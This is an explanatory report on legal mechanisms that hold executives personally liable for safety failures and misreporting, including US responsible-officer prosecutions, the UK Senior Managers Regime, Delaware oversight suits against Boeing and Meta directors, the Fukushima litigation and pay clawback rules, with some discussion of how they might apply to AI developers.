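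Sometimes the junior employee is the person who deceived the regulator, as the Justice Department concluded in the Boeing case. But a subordinate may also be carrying out a decision made higher up. Schmidt told his sentencing judge that he had followed talking points from his superiors and felt misused by Volkswagen. At Uber, Sullivan had told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the breach, but prosecutors never charged Kalanick.

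In the Gree case, punishment differed between companies as well as between ranks. The Chinese manufacturer obtained a deferred prosecution agreement as part of a $91 million settlement, while the two American importers went to prison. A defense lawyer called this a two-tiered justice system. The nuclear reporting rules offer one way to narrow the gap between ranks, because they require the company to report a serious defect to a director or responsible officer, who can then no longer claim not to have been told.

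## Liability that follows from holding a senior post

Prosecutors could convict Gree's two executives because messages proved what the men knew. In a larger company such proof may not exist, because bad news usually passes through several managers before reaching the chief executive, and each has reasons to soften it or hold it back. If four managers in a row each pass on 80% of warnings, the chief executive hears only 41% of them (0.8^4). A chief executive who openly discourages such news will hear even less, and will be harder to convict under a law that punishes only people who knew of the risk.

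Some laws remove that advantage by attaching liability to the post. The harshest require no proof of what the executive knew. Under milder ones, liability depends on whether the executive took reasonable steps, which is closer to an ordinary negligence test.

### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

In US food and drug law, a court can convict a "responsible corporate officer" without proof that the officer knew of the violation. The doctrine comes from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping mislabeled and substandard drugs. The jury convicted him but could not agree about the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four. It reasoned that consumers cannot protect themselves against bad drugs, so Congress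 had placed the risk on people in a position to prevent the harm.

*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to John Park, chief executive of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and wrote to him. Colleagues told Park that the local vice president was dealing with it, but a second inspection in 1972 found that rodents were still getting at the food. Park argued that he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. Prosecutors answered that he had already received a similar warning about a Philadelphia warehouse, so he had reason to doubt that the delegation was working. The jury convicted him and the judge fined him $250.

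The Supreme Court upheld that conviction too, by six votes to three. Prosecutors must prove that the violation happened, that the executive's position carried the authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that the executive failed to do so, so a job title alone is not enough. The executive can raise an impossibility defense by producing evidence that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. That defense might succeed for a manager whose board refused to pay for repairs, but it could not succeed for Park because he had the authority to do more.

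Prosecutors have applied the doctrine to misleading safety claims. In 2007 an affiliate of Purdue Pharma admitted that its staff had marketed the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than other opioids. Three executives pleaded guilty to misbranding as responsible corporate officers, without admitting that they had known about the claims. They received probation and paid a total of $34.5 million. The government barred them from federal health programs for 12 years, although an appeals court later told it to justify the length of the ban.

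The dispute over prison was sharpest in the case of Quality Egg, an Iowa company that Jack DeCoster owned and his son Peter helped to run. In 2010 about 56,000 people fell ill from eggs contaminated with salmonella. JD Supra, a legal publisher, reports that the company's employees had falsified records, lied to auditors and misled regulators. But prosecutors accepted in the plea agreement that they had found nobody at the company who knew at the time that the eggs were contaminated. Both DeCosters pleaded guilty to misdemeanors. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Prison sentence for responsible corporate actors upheld*, each man received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

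A federal appeals court upheld the DeCosters' three-month sentences in July 2016 by two votes to one. Judge Diana Murphy (2016) wrote the main opinion. Justia's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) summarizes it as finding that the law did not require the DeCosters to have known of the violation and that their sentences were not grossly disproportionate. Judge Raymond Gruender also voted to uphold the sentences but stressed that the two men had been negligent. Judge Beam dissented in *United States v. Austin DeCoster*, objecting to imprisoning them without proof of a guilty mind. The full court refused to rehear the case, as Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied* reports, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in 2017. Because Gruender relied on negligence, the ruling is weak support for imprisoning an executive who had taken reasonable care.

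The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies only where a statute allows conviction without proof of intent. Food, drug and medical device law allows this, and courts have also used the doctrine under some environmental statutes. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI models.

### The UK Senior Managers Regime

Britain chose a milder rule after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided accountability "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", according to the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The resulting regime began for banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The PRA, which is part of the Bank of England, enforces it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

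A regulator must approve a person as fit for a top post, such as chief executive, finance chief or chair of the risk committee, before he or she takes it. The firm then writes a statement of responsibilities, which lists what the manager answers for, and a map of how it divides responsibilities among its managers. It must assign certain duties, such as overseeing outsourcing and protecting whistleblowers, to a named manager. Each manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that his or her part of the business follows the rules. If that part breaks the rules, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but must prove that the steps were inadequate. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before it took effect.

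Firms must also check each year that staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs, if those jobs pose significant risks to the firm or its customers. They do this without needing a regulator's approval. The "certification" in the regime's name refers to this check and is unrelated to the signed certifications required by Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Carlos Abarca and the supplier's letter

TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018. SABIS, a technology business owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built it and would run it. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), the written responsibilities of Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, included designing and managing the move. He was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had previously run.

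SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors and considered four of them critical. Some services had already gone live on the new platform, with repeated faults. On April 5 SABIS told Abarca by letter that three of the four critical subcontractors had confirmed they were ready. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS wrote that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". The fourth confirmation arrived five days later. All but one of the four confirmations listed unfinished work or tests.

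On April 17, Abarca signed an attestation for TSB's board. He wrote that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed that it would meet its obligations, and that "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board received 972 pages recommending the move, but not the SABIS letter. When the platform went live, customers lost access to online, telephone and branch services. The disruption affected 1.9 million people, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

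The PRA found that Abarca had relied too readily on SABIS's letter, which was partly a statement of what the company expected to happen. He had not asked for an updated letter after the remaining tests, checked whether SABIS had questioned its subcontractors' assurances, or made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the earlier faults. The PRA did not accuse him of lying or recklessness. It set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then took off 30% because he settled, which left £81,620. TSB paid the PRA £18.9 million.

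"The platform is ready" is as vague a claim as "this model is safe to release". The PRA could still act without defining readiness or proving that Abarca knew the platform was unready, because it asked only what he had done to check. Under a similar rule, an AI executive who passed an outside tester's optimistic letter to the board without checking it would be open to the same criticism. But the PRA opened its investigation after a very public failure, and a manager who had checked as little before a successful launch would probably have escaped attention.

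### Penalties and reforms in Britain

Penalties have been rare. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reported that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. It predicted more fines within two years. Eight of the 47 investigations concerned honesty, integrity or reputation, according to Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality*.

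Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, received the best-known penalties under the regime, for his own conduct rather than for failures in his department. In 2018 the two regulators fined him £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban and a fine of about £1.1 million because he approved a letter that misled the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

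A separate criminal offense covers senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* described the offense when it came into force in March 2016. Prosecutors must show that the manager knew the decision might cause the bank to fail and that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. The offense doesn't cover reckless managers whose banks survive, and there is no publicly known prosecution.

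The government and regulators are trying to halve the cost of the regime to firms. After consultations in 2025, the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) eased rules on matters such as criminal record checks and temporary cover for absent managers, mostly from April 24, 2026. A&O Shearman's *HMT response to consultation feedback on reforming the SMCR* (2026) reports that the government plans larger changes. It would remove the annual certification of less senior staff from statute, leaving regulators to design a replacement, and let firms simply notify regulators of some senior appointments. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) notes that these larger changes depend on a new financial services bill. The reforms reduce advance checks on managers, but managers remain individually accountable for what they do in the job.

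### Managers who answer for information given to Ofcom

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 applies a similar standard directly to misreporting. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from online platforms and search services, and can require a company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure that it complies. The company commits a crime if it fails to comply, or if it knowingly or recklessly gives a false answer. The named manager also commits a crime if he or she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offense. These offenses can carry up to two years in prison. A manager who didn't know the company had named him or her has a defense.

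Prosecutors must therefore prove that the company was at least reckless in giving a false answer, but they don't have to prove that the named manager was. The manager has a strong reason to find out how colleagues prepared the answer. The duty begins only when Ofcom asks a question, so a company that hides a danger Ofcom hasn't asked about does not commit this offense. Ofcom can also find it hard to enforce the duty against foreign companies. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its demands, and 4chan refused to pay.

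### Whether this liability changes conduct

The evidence from British banks is favorable but weak. For its 2020 evaluation, the Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed 140 firms and a group of their senior managers. Of the managers, 94% said the regime had improved behavior, but they were answering the body that approves their appointments. It was unclear whether the regime had made firms cut the pay of managers at fault more often. For *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, Hickman and Brener (2025) interviewed people who had implemented the regime or worked under it. The interviewees agreed that documentation and accountability had improved, but were divided about culture. They thought the lack of enforcement mattered mainly because of the signal it sent. Neither study compared banks under the regime with similar banks outside it.

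South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act requires the people who run a business to set up a safety system with enough staff and money, and to prevent accidents from recurring. If they breach these duties and a worker dies, they face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's text of the Act (2021). The Act took effect in January 2022 for businesses with 50 or more employees, and two years later for those with five to 49.

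In the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, Park, Woo and Lee used that delay to compare changes in accident rates from 2017 to 2023 at businesses that the Act did and did not yet cover. The difference between those changes measures the Act's effect if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths nationwide, although rates of occupational disease in construction did fall. The study covers only two years of enforcement, and smaller businesses may have improved early because they knew the Act would later cover them, which would hide some of its effect.

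Raw death counts look more favorable to the Act, but they are weaker evidence of its effect. Bizhankook reports that construction deaths fell from 341 in 2022 to 276 in 2024, during a building slump. The workplace death rate was also falling long before the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) shows that it fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021.

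Weak enforcement may explain the disappointing results. In August 2025, the National Assembly's research service reviewed all 1,252 cases under the Act and found that authorities had yet to resolve 73% of them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. Courts acquitted 10.7% of the defendants they ruled on, compared with 3.1% in criminal cases generally, and suspended 85.7% of sentences. The average fine was 72.8 million won, or roughly $50,000.

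Prosecutors have also struggled to secure convictions and long sentences for company leaders. Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* describes the February 2026 acquittal of the chairman of Sampyo Industries over a quarry collapse. A separate chief executive ran the company's safety organization, and the court found no proof that the chairman had stopped him from doing his job. In April an appeals court reduced a 15-year sentence to four years for the chief executive of Aricell, a battery maker where a fire killed 23 people. Prosecutors have appealed both rulings.

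All of this research concerns accidents or general behavior, so it does not show whether executives report dangers more honestly when their post makes them liable. Harsher punishment after an accident could even give them a stronger reason to hide what they knew beforehand.

### Fairness, paperwork and recruitment

Critics of the Quality Egg sentences, including a lawyer quoted in Legal Newsline's *Salmonella case brings corporate culpability into focus*, consider it unjust to imprison someone without proving intent or knowledge. Defenders reply that executives choose these jobs, are well paid for them and have powers nobody else in the company has. That is a good argument for fines and bans, especially where the regulator must prove a lack of reasonable care. It is much less persuasive for prison, because it would also allow a court to jail a careful executive whom subordinates had deceived.

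Another objection is that executives will protect themselves with paperwork instead of improving safety. Shortly after the Korean law took effect, Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reported that staff were compiling files to shield their chief executives. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* similarly warns that British firms may treat box-ticking as a sound culture. Some of that paperwork is useful because it records who received a warning and what they did about it. TSB's many documents didn't protect Abarca, because the PRA looked at whether he had tested the claims in them. Paperwork protects executives most where a regulator or court accepts the existence of a safety system as enough.

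Liability may also put off good candidates. Hickman and Brener's interviewees raised concerns about recruitment and retention. Some of those the PRA consulted for its evaluation saw a risk that firms might be tempted to put forward candidates who resembled past ones, to make approval easier. The PRA also found that early nervousness had faded as managers became used to the regime. This evidence records people's concerns and doesn't show how many turned down a job. The risk of losing candidates could be greater for AI developers, because few people can judge a model's dangers and those who can have other well-paid options. A developer could make such a post more attractive by giving its holder the staff and authority to delay a release, which the holder would need anyway to take reasonable steps.

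## Directors' duty to oversee safety

Under Delaware company law, shareholders who want to hold directors liable for poor safety oversight must show that the directors acted in bad faith, which here means knowingly neglecting their duty. This is harder to prove than the inadequate checking for which a British regulator could fine Carlos Abarca. The oversight duty, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case, matters to safety misreporting mainly because it gives boards a reason to ask about safety problems.

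### Bad faith as the test

Caremark International, a health-care company, pleaded guilty to mail fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Fines and reimbursements cost it about $250 million, and shareholders sued, arguing that its directors should have noticed the problem. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that a reporting system exists, but he called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

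The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Either way, they must have known they were not doing their job. The shareholders sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million over its failure to report suspicious transactions. AmSouth's board had received regular compliance reports, so the claim failed even though the system had missed the problem.

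### Blue Bell and the missing minutes

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's claim against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, to go ahead. In early 2015, listeria from the company's plants had killed three people, and it had to recall all its products and lay off more than a third of its workforce. Under the rule the court applied, quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), a court can infer bad faith if a board has made no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation". Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out that Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty is not limited to listed companies.

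Blue Bell's managers had received repeated positive tests for listeria, and the court relied heavily on the absence of any discussion of them in the board's minutes. The company had nominally complied with food-safety regulations, but the court reasoned that this was management's routine work and did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

### What Boeing's board discussed

In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied *Marchand* (2019) to the 737 MAX and found the allegations "remarkably similar" to those in the earlier case.

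| | Blue Bell | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | None covered food safety | Five committees, none responsible for airplane safety |
| Reports from management | No rule required regular safety reports | Management reported on safety when it chose to |
| Board meetings | No sign of regular discussion of food safety | No regular discussion of airplane safety until April 2019 |
| Warnings that managers had | Positive listeria tests | Employee complaints, and an analysis showing that a slow pilot response to MCAS could be catastrophic |
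| What the board heard | Some favorable information | Repeated assurances that the 737 MAX was safe |

Boeing's audit committee was responsible for risk in general, but its charter did not mention airplane safety. According to the complaint, the committee never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the start of development and the grounding. Three people present when the board approved the aircraft in August 2011 said that no director asked how larger engines would affect safety. Boeing's Safety Review Board, which handled engineers' concerns, had no way to report to the directors.

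The directors pointed out that their papers mentioned "safety" many times. Zurn found that these mentions were mostly slogans or referred to the safety of factory workers. The directors also argued that they had monitored the FAA's certification of the aircraft. She replied that they had done so to track production and revenue, and that meeting a regulator's minimum requirements did not amount to oversight.

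The shareholders' second theory was that the board ignored the Lion Air crash. Muilenburg first wrote to the directors about it a week later. Their first call about it, on November 23, was optional. The December board meeting dealt with restoring profitability and efficiency, and the audit committee discussed the crash as part of five-minute slots on supply chains, factory disruption and legal issues. In February 2019, the month before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the board formally decided to delay any investigation of its own.

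Zurn relied partly on an email from one director, Arthur Collins, to another, David Calhoun, as evidence that the directors knew they were falling short. Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality, and recalled that meetings at the medical-device company Medtronic, where both had served, began with product safety. He wrote the email five days after the second crash, so it is weaker evidence of what the directors knew before then. Calhoun later told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the fleet. Zurn treated those statements as knowingly false, and as a sign that Calhoun knew what the board should have done. She also allowed the shareholders to pursue the false statements as a separate breach of duty.

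At this stage a judge assumes that properly detailed allegations are true, so the ruling only allowed the case to continue. No court ever found Boeing's directors liable.

A board can fall well short of good oversight without breaching its Caremark duty. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds over the Russian cyberattack. Two committees were responsible for cybersecurity, but the shareholders alleged that neither had reported to the full board on it in more than two years. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock thought this fell short of good practice but did not amount to bad faith. He also noted that the directors had not allowed SolarWinds to break the law. Successful Caremark claims had mostly involved companies that broke safety or other regulations, and Delaware courts have been reluctant to extend the duty to ordinary business risks. Directors in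 an industry with few binding safety rules therefore have an additional defense.

### Officers and the McDonald's ruling

In January 2023, the Court of Chancery held for the first time that officers also owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued David Fairhurst, its former global head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers must gather information about their own area and report serious warnings upward. If a warning is alarming enough, an officer may have to report it even when it concerns someone else's area. Like directors, officers breach this duty only by acting in bad faith.

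The ruling fits safety misreporting well because an officer who runs testing is much closer to the results than any director. A chief safety officer who deliberately kept a dangerous result from the board would be an obvious defendant. But the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to bring it. In March 2023 Laster found that McDonald's directors had responded to the warnings they received and were therefore capable of deciding whether to sue Fairhurst, so he dismissed the shareholders' case. The claims against Boeing's officers had failed in 2021 for a similar reason.

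### From records to settlement

Shareholders usually begin by demanding company records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, because they need specific facts for their complaint and can't yet question witnesses or demand evidence through a lawsuit. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages. Zurn inferred that if a document helpful to the directors was missing from this collection, it did not exist, so omissions from the minutes counted against the board. Strine (2024), who wrote the *Marchand* opinion as Delaware's chief justice, says that judges expect minutes on critical issues to record the main factors the board considered and identify the documents it read.

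The shareholders then file a derivative suit on the company's behalf. Before a court will hear it, they must either ask the board to sue and show that it wrongly refused, or show that asking would be futile. Asking is futile if at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Boeing's shareholders made that argument about nine of 12 directors.

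Personal loyalty can also make a director unfit to decide whether the company should sue. The Blue Bell shareholder wanted to sue two of the company's executives as well as its board, and the court had to decide whether one director, W. J. Rankin, was independent of the Kruse family, which had long run the company. Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* summarizes why the court doubted that he was. Rankin had worked at Blue Bell for decades, the family had promoted him, and a community fundraising campaign had led to a building being named after him.

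The defendants normally respond with a motion to dismiss, which tests both the board's independence and the strength of the claim. Courts dismiss most oversight claims at this stage. If the case survives, the shareholders can demand internal messages and question directors under oath, and the pressure to settle increases. The court must approve any settlement, because the shareholders are giving up a claim that belongs to the company.

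The case against the leaders of Meta, Facebook's parent company, took eight years to go through these stages. Shareholders blamed the board for the privacy violations revealed by the Cambridge Analytica scandal and for breaches of a 2012 FTC order. Meta paid the FTC $5 billion in 2019. PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures* reports that the first shareholder sued in April 2018, and that others needed a separate trial to obtain board records in 2019. The court refused to dismiss the main claims in May 2023. The plaintiffs then collected over 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses. They also accused Sheryl Sandberg, the former chief operating officer, and a director of failing to preserve evidence, and the court partly granted their request for sanctions.

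The trial opened on July 16, 2025, and the two sides settled the next morning, before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) describes the lawsuit as the first Caremark case to reach trial. Because it settled, no court has yet decided after a full trial what a board must do to satisfy its oversight duty.

### Who paid

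Boeing's directors settled the shareholders' lawsuit for $237.5 million, and the court approved the deal in February 2022. The directors' insurers paid, and MarketBeat's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021) reports that neither the directors nor Boeing had to contribute. The money went to Boeing after legal fees, and the shareholders' lawyers requested nearly $30 million in fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*. In 2020 Boeing had estimated its losses from the crashes and the grounding at more than $22 billion, so the settlement recovered about 1% of them.

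Meta's $190 million settlement, which the court had approved by April 2026, also came from insurance rather than the executives' own money, as Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* reports. The shareholders had originally sought at least $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The defendants included one of the richest people in the world, so inability to pay does not explain why the settlement was so much smaller.

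Supporters of these suits point to the reforms that settlements include alongside money. Boeing agreed to create an ombudsperson program for engineers who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, and to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety (The Columbian, *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*). Meta's board accepted new policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers. These changes could help bad news reach directors, but there is little evidence of how well they work. In January 2024, nearly two years after a court approved the Boeing settlement, a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX in flight.

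The duty therefore poses little financial threat to individual directors. It may have more effect through embarrassment, since the lawsuits made public what the Boeing board discussed and forced Meta's leaders to answer questions under oath.

### What exculpation covers

Since 1986 Delaware has allowed a company's charter to include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for careless conduct, even gross negligence. Most large companies have one. The clause cannot cover bad faith, disloyalty or deliberate lawbreaking, so directors can still face a Caremark claim. But at a company with such a clause, shareholders who can prove only that the board was grossly careless about safety will recover nothing from the directors.

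A 2022 amendment lets companies extend exculpation to top officers, such as the chief executive and finance chief, if shareholders vote to change the charter. This protection covers only direct claims, in which shareholders sue over a harm to themselves, such as being given carelessly prepared information about a merger. It does not cover claims by the company or derivative suits. The company can still sue a finance chief whose gross negligence costs it $1 billion, whereas a charter clause would normally protect an equally careless director.

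Officers therefore have less legal protection than directors in a typical safety case. The difference matters less in practice because an impartial board can decline to sue officers.

### Delaware's 2025 changes

Delaware passed Senate Bill 21 in March 2025, after Tesla and several other companies had moved their legal homes out of the state. The law narrows the records that shareholders can demand under Section 220. They can still get the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials that directors received for their decisions. They can generally get other specific records, usually including emails, only by showing a compelling need and strong evidence that those records are necessary.

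The new rules will probably affect safety claims unevenly. Shareholders could still see that Boeing's board had no safety committee and that its minutes did not cover safety, so a claim that a board set up no oversight system could survive. The Collins email would be much harder to obtain. Shareholders will therefore find it harder to show that directors ignored a private warning, and companies have a new reason to keep sensitive discussions out of their formal papers. A company that keeps no minutes at all gains less, because the court can order it to produce an equivalent.

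Senate Bill 21 also protects most deals between a company and its controlling shareholder from challenge if either a committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders approve them in the required way. A person with less than a third of the votes no longer counts as a controller unless they can elect a majority of the board. Controllers also cannot owe damages for carelessness in that role. These provisions do not change the Caremark test. They matter more when shareholders accuse a board of favoring its founder. Meta's shareholders, for example, alleged that the company overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability.

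In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, a shareholder argued that the new protections for deals unconstitutionally took power from the Court of Chancery, and that Delaware could not apply them to past transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in early 2026. The challenge did not concern the limits on shareholders' access to records.

### Evidence from Nevada

Nevada offers a partial test of stronger legal protection for directors and officers. Under a 2001 state law, they generally owe damages only if they breached their duties through intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. *What Happens in Nevada?*, a 2014 study by Michal Barzuza and David Smith, found that companies incorporated there were 30% to 40% more likely than those incorporated elsewhere to report financial results they later had to restate.

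Nevada's law may not have caused those errors. Companies choose where to incorporate, and managers who expect to need protection have more reason to choose Nevada. Barzuza and Smith's main explanation is this self-selection. If it accounts for the whole difference, stricter liability for the same companies might not improve their reporting.

Another 2014 study, by Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust, tried to reduce this problem by examining companies that were already in Nevada when the law changed in 2001, and so had not moved there for the new protections. After the change, those companies lost value and performed worse than comparable companies elsewhere, which suggests that weaker liability did some harm. But in 2018 Ofer Eldar found no overall loss of value and possible benefits for some small companies. None of these studies measured whether companies disclosed physical dangers honestly,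 and restatements are only a weak proxy for that.

### Tokyo Electric Power and the tsunami forecast

Japanese law allows shareholders to recover from directors who were merely careless, and a Japanese court has made a far larger award than any in Delaware. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, cut off the power that cooled its reactors and caused three meltdowns. Shareholders of the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, brought a derivative suit against five former executives. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, then worth roughly $97 billion.

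The dispute centered on a 2002 forecast by a Japanese government body, which estimated a roughly 20% chance that a major tsunami earthquake would strike somewhere along a long stretch of the Pacific coast within 30 years. In 2008 the company used that forecast to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 meters at Fukushima Daiichi, where the main buildings stood about 10 meters above sea level. Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, asked a civil engineering society to study the method further instead of ordering new defenses. The company did not give the nuclear regulator the 15.7-meter figure until March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

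The District Court considered the government's assessment reliable enough to require action. It accepted that a further study was reasonable, but held that the company could not leave the plant unprotected in the meantime. It also found that making the important buildings watertight might well have prevented the disaster. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award, holding that the assessment had not given the executives sufficient reason to expect such a tsunami or to take urgent measures. The shareholders appealed to Japan's Supreme Court.

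The criminal case over the Fukushima nuclear accident also depended on whether executives could have foreseen the tsunami. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel forced the indictment of three former TEPCO executives in 2016 over 44 deaths, mostly of hospital patients who died during or after the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, finding that they could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty to have a duty to shut down the plant. An appeals court upheld the acquittals in 2023. The former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in 2024, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final in March 2025.

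Judges who examined the same forecast thus disagreed about what it required, and their rulings differed by 13 trillion yen. Requiring more certainty before executives must act protects them from being judged in hindsight, but it also lets them wait when a warning is credible and the possible harm is enormous. Waiting is especially attractive if the precaution is expensive and the harm may not occur for decades.

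A Delaware court would probably not have reached that question. Tokyo Electric Power had calculated the height of the wave, and a senior executive had considered the result and asked for more research. Shareholders would have had to show that this was a deliberate refusal to act, because an inadequate response made in good faith does not breach the Caremark duty.

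## Taking back executives' pay

Insurers paid for the Boeing and Meta settlements, so the directors paid nothing themselves. A clawback, which recovers pay that an executive has already received, is harder to pass on to someone else. Federal law requires listed companies to claw back pay only after certain mistakes in their accounts. To recover pay over a hidden danger, a company usually needs a broader policy of its own.

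### Section 304 and Rule 10D-1

Congress created the first federal clawback in Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that also introduced executives' certifications. Section 304 appears in the U.S. Code as *Forfeiture of certain bonuses and profits*. The SEC adopted the second, Rule 10D-1, in 2022 under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Rule 10D-1 bars stock exchanges from listing a company that lacks a suitable recovery policy, so SpaceX and Anthropic need one.

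| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | The chief executive and the finance chief | All current and former executive officers, including heads of main business units and others who make policy |
| Trigger | A restatement that results from misconduct | Any restatement that corrects a material error, or an error that would become material if the company left it alone or corrected it in the current year's accounts |
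| Period | The 12 months after the company first issued the faulty accounts | The three completed financial years before the company concluded, or should have concluded, that it had to restate |
| Pay reached | All bonuses, incentive pay and share awards, plus profits from selling the company's securities | Only the excess part of pay that depended on a financial measure, the share price or total shareholder return |
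| Fault | Misconduct, though not necessarily the executive's own | None |
| Who enforces it | The SEC | The company, which the exchange can delist if it fails to act |
| Indemnification | The statute does not mention it, but a federal appeals court refused to allow it in 2010 | The company may not indemnify the executive |

The SEC has seldom used Section 304, but has used it against executives it did not accuse of wrongdoing. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million after other people at the company had falsified its accounts. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court confirmed that Section 304 applies even when the misconduct was not the executive's own.

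Recovery under Rule 10D-1 does not require misconduct. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) explains that executives should not keep money they would not have received if the accounts had been right. The board can abandon recovery only in a few situations, such as when enforcement would cost more than it would recover. An executive may buy insurance against the loss, but the company cannot pay the premium.

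### A bonus recomputed after a restatement

Suppose an AI developer's chief executive earns a bonus of $2 million if annual revenue reaches $10 billion, plus 0.1% of any revenue above that. The company reports revenue of $13 billion. Two years later, it finds that it recorded some sales too early and restates the figure as $11.5 billion.

- **Original bonus:** $2 million + $3 million = $5 million
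- **Recomputed bonus:** $2 million + $1.5 million = $3.5 million
- **Amount to repay under Rule 10D-1:** $1.5 million

She owes the full $1.5 million even if she paid 40% of it in tax and kept only $900,000, although she may be able to reclaim the tax. If the board had originally used its discretion to cut her bonus to $4 million, she would owe $500,000.

If misconduct had caused the error, the SEC could use Section 304 to demand the whole $5 million, provided she received it in the 12 months after the company issued the original accounts. She would also owe any share awards she received and any profit she made from selling the company's shares during those months.

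Companies rarely recover executives' pay. The National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) counted 235 companies that reported correcting an error in past accounts in 2025. Only eight recovered pay under the rule, up from two in 2024. An error may not lead to recovery because it is too small to require a restatement or does not affect the measure that determined an executive's bonus.

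Those counts rely on check boxes on the covers of annual reports. On November 13, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed removing the check boxes, along with some of the disclosure about how companies apply their clawback policies. The proposal would not change the recovery rules. According to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026), the changes would not take effect before the 2027 season of annual shareholder meetings.

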